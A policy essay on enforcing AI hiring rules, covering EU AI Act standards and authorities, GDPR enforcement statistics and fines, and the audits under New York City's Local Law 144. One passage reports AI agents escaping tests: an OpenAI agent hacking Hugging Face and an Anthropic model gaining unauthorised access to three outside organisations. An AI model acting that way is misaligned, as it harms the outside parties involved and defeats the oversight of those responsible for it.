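The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that officials wanted more time to deal with comments. A draft was out by June, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). So in the spring of 2026, a vendor whose duties were due to start in August had no harmonised standard to follow and no final guidelines on whether its product was high-risk.

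Lawmakers responded by postponing the rules, by 16 months for Annex III uses such as hiring. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attribute the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems. The EU could have kept the original date and let companies demonstrate compliance in their own way, which the Act allows. Large companies could have paid lawyers to build that case, but many small vendors would have had to guess what was required. Still, the postponement meant that the timetable of the two private associations writing the standards helped decide when the law took effect.

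### What the standards settle so far

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole procedure. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month. The table shows each standard's status in July, as described in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), with the entry for EN 18286 updated.

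| Standard | Position |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Gives a presumption of compliance since October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Taxonomy (prEN 18288) | Public consultation until 16 July 2026 |
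| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Consultation over; committee working through comments before a new vote |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | With the Commission; consultation expected in September 2026 |
| Data quality and governance (prEN 18284) | With the Commission; consultation expected in September 2026 |

The bias standard, which a hiring vendor needs most, is among the furthest behind. EN 18286 went out for consultation at the end of October 2025 and took almost a year to reach the Official Journal. If the bias standard went out for consultation in September 2026 as planned and takes as long, vendors will be able to rely on it from about September 2027. That would leave them three months to test their tools against it before the high-risk duties begin.

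The quality management standard EN 18286 gives providers a clear route to compliance with Article 17, which requires written procedures and named responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but a vendor can follow it perfectly without learning whether an impact ratio of 0.4 is acceptable.

The bias standard may not settle that question either. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A vendor could specify that its tool should find qualified people at the same rate in every group, and then treat the low impact ratio as an expected result. The word "includes" means the draft may also cover other kinds of bias, and discrimination law applies whatever the vendor specifies.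 But the draft on risk is similar in that providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. According to DIN, the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Leaving the numbers open makes sense because the same standards have to cover hiring tools, exam scoring and border control, and no single threshold would suit them all. Companies will probably know how to choose a measure, justify it and record the choice, but the choice will remain theirs. That makes the rule easier to carry out and gives an authority something definite to inspect, although the record is the easiest part to inspect.

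By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for developers of general-purpose models, and instead pointed to a code of practice that most of the relevant developers have signed. But the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of compliance.

### Nobody has the whole picture

A company can follow even a precise standard only if it has the necessary information. A supermarket chain might screen job applications with a tool that a vendor built on another company's language model. The model's developer knows what text it trained the model on, but not that the model is now used to rank applicants for cashier jobs. The vendor knows how it adapted and tested the model, but never saw the original training data. The supermarket knows who applied and which hires turned out to be good at the job, but can't tell why one CV scored higher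 than another. If the tool gives people lower scores for gaps in their employment because of something the model learned in training, no single company has all the evidence needed to explain it.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* that several organisations, connected by flows of data, often produce an outcome together, and that each can see only a short way along the chain. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". A supermarket, for example, may know its vendor but not which model the vendor uses or which cloud company runs it.

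The chain can also change after everyone has done their checks. If the vendor tests its tool in January and the developer replaces the underlying model in March, the January results are for a tool that no longer exists. Developers often let customers stay on an older version, but only for a limited time.

The AI Act deals with this by helping the provider get information from others. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The documentation that model developers must provide under Article 53 also helps. But suppliers are allowed to protect their trade secrets, and a vendor with ten employees has little bargaining power with one of the largest AI companies. It will probably get the standard documentation, which the developer wrote without hiring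 in mind.

Article 4a makes it harder still to combine the information needed to detect bias, because a supermarket that collects data on applicants' ethnicity for this purpose may not pass them to the vendor. The supermarket could compare the data with the tool's scores itself and send only the totals. This would work if it wanted to know the result and had someone who could do the statistics.

### What an authority would have to check

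An inspector starts with less information than any of these companies. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask how much access an auditor needs to test an AI system meaningfully. More access reveals more, but it also puts trade secrets and personal data at risk and takes up the time of auditors, who have limited budgets. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least "black-box" access, meaning they can submit any input and see the output, but not the system's inner workings.

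In a black-box test of a hiring tool, an inspector could submit pairs of invented CVs that are identical except for the name. If "Fatima" regularly scores lower than "Anna", the tool must be reacting to the name, because nothing else differs. The inspector can run this test before the tool goes on sale, and can use it on a competitor's product that works in a different way. However, black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so an authority that wants to know whether a company took proper care still needs the company's records.

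The AI Act goes further than this minimum. National authorities can demand documentation and data sets, and in some circumstances the source code.

Even with full access, an auditor has to decide how much evidence is enough. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the tool selects both groups at the same rate, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely were the presumption true. This resembles the burden of proof in a trial.

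Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. If the tool gave both groups the same chance, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in three, so the inspector can't show bias from these numbers. With 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the ratio is the same, but chance would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 400 times. A small employer may therefore never produce enough data to show that its tool is biased, even if it is. Lawmakers could instead make the company prove that its tool is fair, but a small employer with a fair tool would not have enough data to prove that either.

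An authority also has to find out that a company uses such a tool, and state auditors found that New York City was weak at this when enforcing its bias-audit law. EU authorities have had these problems with personal data since 2018, and their record gives some idea of what to expect.

### How often a GDPR case ends in a fine

Each EU country has a data protection authority that receives complaints and can open its own investigations. *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of official statistics by the Austrian campaign group noyb, finds that on average only 1.3% of the authorities' cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, at 0.03%. Ireland, where most of the large American technology companies have their European headquarters, issued fines in 0.26% of cases.

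The authorities did not necessarily fail in the other 98.7% of cases. Some complaints have no merit. In other cases, the company fixes the problem once the authority writes to it, which may be all the complainant wanted. Authorities can also issue orders and reprimands. noyb files many complaints itself and has an interest in showing that they fail. Its comparison with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022 is a bit unfair, since a camera can detect speeding in a fraction of a second. But the Spanish authority imposed fines in only 2.5% of cases that year, although many complaints were about simple matters such as unlawful cookie banners.

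The chance that a company breaking the law gets fined is also lower than 1.3%, because most breaches never become a case. If authorities open a case for one breach in ten, the chance falls to 0.13%. For the invented company that would have to pay 1 million euros a year to comply, compliance paid off only when the yearly chance of a sanction was above 1.7%, even counting lost sales and reputation. Authorities presumably concentrate on serious breaches, so a company that harms thousands of people is more likely than average to be fined. But its chance of a fine would have to be more than ten times the 0.13% for compliance to pay off in the invented company's case.

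Fines do seem to matter to companies when authorities impose them. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that even a fine against another organisation would.

The authorities often ask for more money, and many have received it. Their budgets rose by up to 130% between 2020 and 2024, according to noyb. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% without a significant increase in fines, and noyb concludes that the authorities lack the will to act rather than the means. That may be true in some countries, but the workload has also grown. Ireland's authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, 12% more, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). These figures imply that it closed about 73 cases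 for every 100 it received in 2025, down from about 94 in 2024.

### Cross-border cases

Complaints about large technology companies usually involve people in many countries. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the data protection authority in the country where the company has its main European base leads the case, and the other authorities comment on its draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, decides. The company deals with one authority instead of 27, but much of Europe's enforcement then depends on a few authorities, above all the Irish one.

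The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2023), a campaign group, found that eight large companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints that Ireland received. Ireland concluded 83% of its cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", a settlement between the complainant and the company. These settlements are quick and can satisfy the person who complained, but they do nothing for other people with the same problem. ICCL argues that using them for repeat offenders or matters that affect many people goes against the Board's guidelines.

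Cases that do not settle can take years. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, noyb complained about the legal basis for Facebook's and Instagram's advertising. Ireland did not announce the resulting fines, totaling 390 million euros, until January 2023, after the Board had overruled its draft decision. noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) reports that five years after the law took effect, more than 85% of noyb's about 800 cases were still undecided, and 470 complaints had been pending for more than a year and a half.

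More recent figures are better. In the summary of its 2025 report, the EDPB counts 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures that year, of which 572 led to final decisions. There were 982 procedures the year before, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board also had no disputes to settle by binding decision in 2024 or 2025. It interprets this as a sign that the authorities increasingly agree, but they may also have become more reluctant to object.

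In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for these cases from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, or up to 27 in complex cases, and will have to finish simple cases within 12. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept, and lets them close a case early if the company has fixed the problem. Under these limits, Ireland would have had to propose a decision on noyb's first complaints about Meta by 2020. But the deadlines do not cover court appeals.

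### Fines on paper

CMS (2026), a law firm that tracks publicly known GDPR fines, puts their total at about 6.11 billion euros and their average at 2.28 million, which implies roughly 2,700 fines. Almost a fifth of the total comes from one fine, the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Ireland has imposed about 4.04 billion euros in fines and collected about 20 million, or 0.5%. The table combines figures from RTÉ (2026), the Irish public broadcaster, and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

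| Year | Fines imposed | Paid by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | more than €530 million | €125,000 |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains that under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and nobody can collect it while an appeal is pending. The Commission told RTÉ that most of the cases were before the courts. A large company has a strong reason to appeal, because it keeps the money while the case runs and may end up paying less. In 2020, for example, a German court in Bonn cut a fine against the telecoms company 1&1 from 9.55 million euros to 900,000. Most of the Irish appeals are undecided, so it is too early to know how much of the 4.04 billion in fines the courts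 will uphold.

The unpaid fines may still have some effect. News of a billion-euro fine probably prompts some managers to check their own routines, as news of environmental penalties did, but a chief financial officer who follows the appeals will find the fine less frightening.

### The AI Act's first months of enforcement

Authorities have had the power to enforce most of the AI Act's current rules since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties have not yet begun. When they do, national authorities will enforce them for most hiring tools. Member states had until August 2025 to name these authorities. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, reports that in September 2026 the Commission's list still had several countries with no designated authority and others waiting for final approval. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act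 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that effective enforcement will depend on countries naming these authorities and giving them adequate resources.

Tools exported from a country without an authority can still be inspected, because other countries can inspect any tool sold on their own territory. But an applicant in that country has nobody to complain to under the Act.

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been more active. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's safety practices with the developer, and which the European Commission describes as a "first tool of choice". In late August 2026, the Office used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs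 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman told the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received such requests.

In two of the cases, AI agents broke out of tests. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

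The relevant duties may not have applied to the companies. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that a test stops being exempt once an agent is loose on the internet. Because the question is undecided, developers cannot be sure what they must do when they test models, and the AI Office cannot be sure what it may demand.

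The AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some of the largest AI developers employ thousands of people. The Office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on models that escape human control, according to the European Commission. The Office also accepts complaints from the public and confidential reports from people who work with AI developers. The confidential reports could be especially useful because employees may already know about problems that would take an inspector months to discover.

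This is weak evidence of how the rules on hiring tools will fare, because the AI Office deals with a few dozen well-known developers, while a national authority will have to oversee a large number of vendors and employers, many of which it has never heard of.

### Whether the difficulty fades with time

Defenders of these laws can reply that every new law is hard to apply at first. Courts interpret the vague words, authorities publish guidance, companies learn from each other's mistakes, and after some years most people know what the rules require. On this view, the AI Act's late standards and missing authorities are normal for a new law and should not be used to judge it.

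The GDPR has been in effect for more than eight years, long enough to test this. Some of its history supports the reply. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2025) describes a mild "orientation phase", when authorities mostly watched the market and finished older cases, and then much heavier enforcement. The number of cross-border procedures is rising. Courts have settled some important points, such as when a credit score counts as an automated decision. In a review, the authorities judged the first five and a half years "successful" and said that awareness of data protection had grown significantly (EDPB, 2023). They were assessing their own work, but few people would deny that companies know more about data protection than they did in 2018.

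Other difficulties have lasted. The Board did not consult on guidelines about pseudonymisation, a technique the GDPR mentions repeatedly, until 2025. When the EDPB (2026) published its report for 2025, it was still working with the Commission on guidelines about how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In 2025 it also asked organisations which ready-made templates, such as a model privacy notice, they would find most useful, although a small company could have used one when the GDPR took effect in 2018.

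The Board has issued 217 opinions since 2018 to keep national authorities consistent. The 29 from 2025 dealt only with certification criteria and with multinational companies' internal rules for data transfers, so they would not have helped a vendor of hiring software. The Board's annual survey used to go to businesses and other outside groups, but the latest one went to the authorities, 18 of which replied, so it is hard to say how clear companies find the Board's guidance.

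The GDPR seems to have become easier for companies to understand faster than it has become easier for authorities to enforce. A court ruling or a good set of guidelines keeps helping everyone who reads it, but authorities have to start a new investigation for each company, and people send more complaints as they learn their rights. Ireland's backlog was growing in the law's eighth year. Changing the rules for slow cross-border cases took new legislation, which will start to apply almost nine years after the GDPR did.

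The AI Act may have a harder time on both counts. Its authorities will have to test software as well as read documents, and the software changes faster than the technology behind most of the GDPR's early cases. Some things should be easier, because many of the Act's terms come from product-safety law, which inspectors have applied for decades, and several countries can build on existing authorities. But companies cannot learn from enforcement of the high-risk duties until it begins. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule on the credit scores until December 2023, more than five and a half years after the GDPR took effect. If its first major ruling on the high-risk duties takes as long, it will come in the summer of 2033.

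## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

New York City began regulating hiring software years before the EU's high-risk duties were due to start. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have searched for the audits, analysed the results and interviewed the auditors, and New York State has examined how the city enforces the law. They found plenty of evidence that the law is misdirected and hard to implement, but much less evidence that it is heavy-handed.

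The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties:

- An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
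- The employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

Candidates can ask for a different selection process. But Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that employers may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires them to agree. A candidate who distrusts the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

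An employer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but candidates cannot sue it under this law. An employer may keep using a tool that did badly in the audit, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law relies on publicity instead of limits. Job seekers who can see how a tool treats people like them are supposed to make better-informed choices and so push employers and vendors towards fairer systems.

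### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer does this when it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

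Take a supermarket chain that chooses cashiers by combining a tool's score with an interview and work experience. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If the chain lowers the score to 33% and raises the interview to 37%, it does not, although the software is the same. (If the chain also uses the score alone to decide whom to interview, the law applies after all, because nothing else counts at that stage.)

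Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer judges its own case, and Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge that judgement. The rule is hard to implement because an outsider would need to know how recruiters weigh a score, which neither the software nor the job advertisement shows.

Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of the tools it covers until most companies considered their own exempt. They interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in 2023 and read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules. Civil society groups submitted 13 comments, software developers seven, employment law firms six and recruitment platforms three. Labour unions had little part in the debate. Some of the researchers had contributed to the civil society comments, so they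 were not neutral about the outcome.

The law also leaves out the companies that build the tools. The city's guidance states that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are probably based elsewhere. American employment law also tends to focus on whoever makes the hiring decision.

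The law appears misdirected because it places the audit duty on employers, most of whom lease their hiring tools. These employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the training data and the tools' inner workings. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. An employer that finds bias can complain to its vendor or switch to another, but it normally cannot fix the model.

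Employers should still bear some responsibility, because they choose how to use the scores. The law also affects some vendors indirectly, because their customers need an audit. A month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them from vendors that were not required to publish anything.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men have a ratio of 1 and the women have a ratio of

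0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators use a ratio of 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would fall to 0.78 if one fewer woman were selected.

An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may be able to justify its hiring method, and one with a ratio of 0.9 may still lose a discrimination case. Local Law 144 adopts the formula but not the threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law also doesn't require audits to cover other measures of fairness, which can contradict this one, or other grounds of discrimination, such as age and disability.

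Many tools score candidates and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the sample's median score. But employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1 for women. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 people, 16 men and four women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25. Even if every employer obeys the rule, it is misdirected because it measures the wrong thing.

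### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for the audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

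| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers of cashiers or warehouse workers. It may also overstate how common the audits were, because the researchers included employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search.

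Wright and colleagues explain that these figures don't prove that 95% of employers ignored the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company that shows no compliance is breaking the law or is exempt from it. They call this problem null compliance, and they list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website, with different legal consequences.

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
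|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one | Yes, if it uses a covered tool meanwhile |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
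| It has put the documents where hardly anyone finds them | Probably, since it must post the audit clearly and conspicuously |

The employers' replies suggest that many relied on the definition. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have had good reasons for this answer, but the researchers could not check.

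Null compliance makes the law hard to enforce, because a missing audit is not good evidence of a breach. It also prevents researchers from measuring the law's effect. They can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If the number of published audits rises from one year to the next, employers may be complying better or using more hiring software.

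The law relies on job seekers making an informed choice, but few could, and even the published documents did not help them much. Some employers put the documents in their website footers, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among privacy notices and diversity statements. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports gave applicants enough information to decide whether to apply, and none showed whether the human recruiters who might otherwise read their CVs were more biased than the tool.

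### Why an employer might withhold an audit

The results Wright and colleagues found looked surprisingly good. Of the 18 reports, 13 remained after removing duplicates, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that, in their experience, many of the available tools, and possibly most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

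One employer had published an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' question.

Employers have a legal reason to keep a bad result to themselves. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, would normally need a complaint before it could obtain such figures. An employer that posts its audit gives them to the agency, and to any rejected applicant's lawyer, for free. Keeping quiet may cost less. A single violation that lasts all year carries a maximum penalty of

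365 × $1,500 = $547,500

and at a 1% chance of the maximum, the expected penalty would be only $5,475. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine. Their example does not quite support this, since it is a 2023 settlement in which the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 after its software had automatically rejected older applicants. But the EEOC did collect that money, whereas by mid-2025 researchers knew of no employer that the city had penalised under Local Law 144.

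A duty to publish is misdirected if it discourages the employers with the worst results from publishing. The legal risk of publishing may have changed since these studies. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC under the previous administration, accuses the Trump administration in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* of attacking the legal protection against selection methods that disadvantage a group without good reason. If federal officials bring fewer cases under that protection, employers have less to fear from posting a low ratio but also less reason to improve it.

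Later evidence shows that some employers publish unflattering figures, which complicates the suspicion that they publish only good results. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding. A single audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two), so a few low ratios spread over many audits can produce a high percentage. With so many small groups, some of the low ratios could also be due to chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

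### What the published audits cannot show

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six that includes two researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours finding and transcribing the audits. The city keeps no central collection, so they searched employers' and auditors' websites for more than a year. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for a particular kind of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applications, though much of it may fall outside the law.

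In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find when the employer first used the tool, although the law says this date must be disclosed. Missing applicant data matters more because it affects the impact ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and a few audits lacked this information for most applicants. The law requires the auditor only to report how many people the calculation leaves out.

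To see how much this can matter, return to the 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who advanced, and add 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and none advanced, 40 of 120 women advanced, or 33.3%, and their impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the figure is 60 of 120, and the ratio rises to 1. In general, if *a* women are known to have applied, *s* of them advanced and *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the women's true selection rate lies between

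*s* / (*a* + *x*)  and  (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for each group, keeping the rate of the most-selected group fixed. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools are biased, but a published ratio of 0.85 is weak evidence of fairness if the auditor doesn't know which groups many of the applicants belong to. An employer could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced, which the law does not require.

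The law also lets auditors leave out impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because a few applicants can change these ratios sharply. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exception makes statistical sense, but it means that the law gives the least information about some of the people with the most reason to worry about bias.

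An audit can also miss a disparity at the employer that relies on it, because the law allows audits based on data pooled from many of a vendor's customers, even if little or none of the data is the employer's own. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women and advance 50 of the men. Nine of them also advance 50 women, but the tenth sets a different passing score and advances only 20. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, a ratio of 0.94, which is close to parity. The tenth employer can post this figure on its website, although its own ratio is 0.4.

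Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues suspect that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens Bank, Pfizer and Burlington contained results from the same analyses, because many of the numbers were identical. The law allows this, so it is a flaw in the rule and not necessarily misconduct by the companies.

Auditors may use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One audit used scores from a random number generator. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Such audits give an employer the document it needs but reveal nothing about its hiring.

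Auditors applied the impact ratio formula inconsistently, even though it is a single division. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

Companies still boasted about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but didn't publish how many applicants it had tested in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The law requires auditors to be independent, but Groves and colleagues found that practitioners disagreed widely over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

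### How the city checked compliance

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly handles matters such as misleading sales practices and workers' schedules, enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to make up for this. Mayuga also reported few complaints and promised an "education-first approach".

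In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and therefore benefits from stricter enforcement. DCI also conducted all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues noticed repeated results.

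The state did not prove the 17 potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. Still, the comparison shows how weak the city's checks were. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. All 32 companies had come to the department's attention because researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had found their audits, so this review missed employers that had published nothing.

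The department depended on complaints to find the others. But applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and those who tried to complain often couldn't get through. When the state's auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports only two complaints about hiring tools during the period.

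The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because a complaint line that loses three-quarters of its test calls would produce few complaints however many employers broke the law. The department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state identified.

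Sources disagree about whether the department had the power to do more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the department could act without a complaint but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the department's choices contributed at least as much to the failure as the wording of the law did.

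### A stricter department in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Levine at first concentrated on hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* describes settlements with delivery apps and with fast food and retail companies that had broken a law on work schedules.

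AI received more attention later in the year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's autumn strategy stressed enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a department with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

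The department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026, though it may have settled cases quietly or have investigations under way. Its new staff could solve the problem of poor reviews fairly quickly, but they would find null compliance harder to address because they would have to find out how recruiters use the software at each employer without an audit.

### What the law cost and what it achieved

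As written, the law could be heavy-handed. It does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant, so the maximum penalty for an employer with 1,000 applicants could be $1,500 a day or $1.5 million a day. Employers unsure which applies may give up a useful tool to be safe. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. But employers can also avoid the law's requirements by giving a tool's score less weight, and the city has shown little sign of imposing large fines. The law probably burdens mainly the employers that comply, which pay for an audit and take on a legal risk that their less scrupulous competitors avoid.

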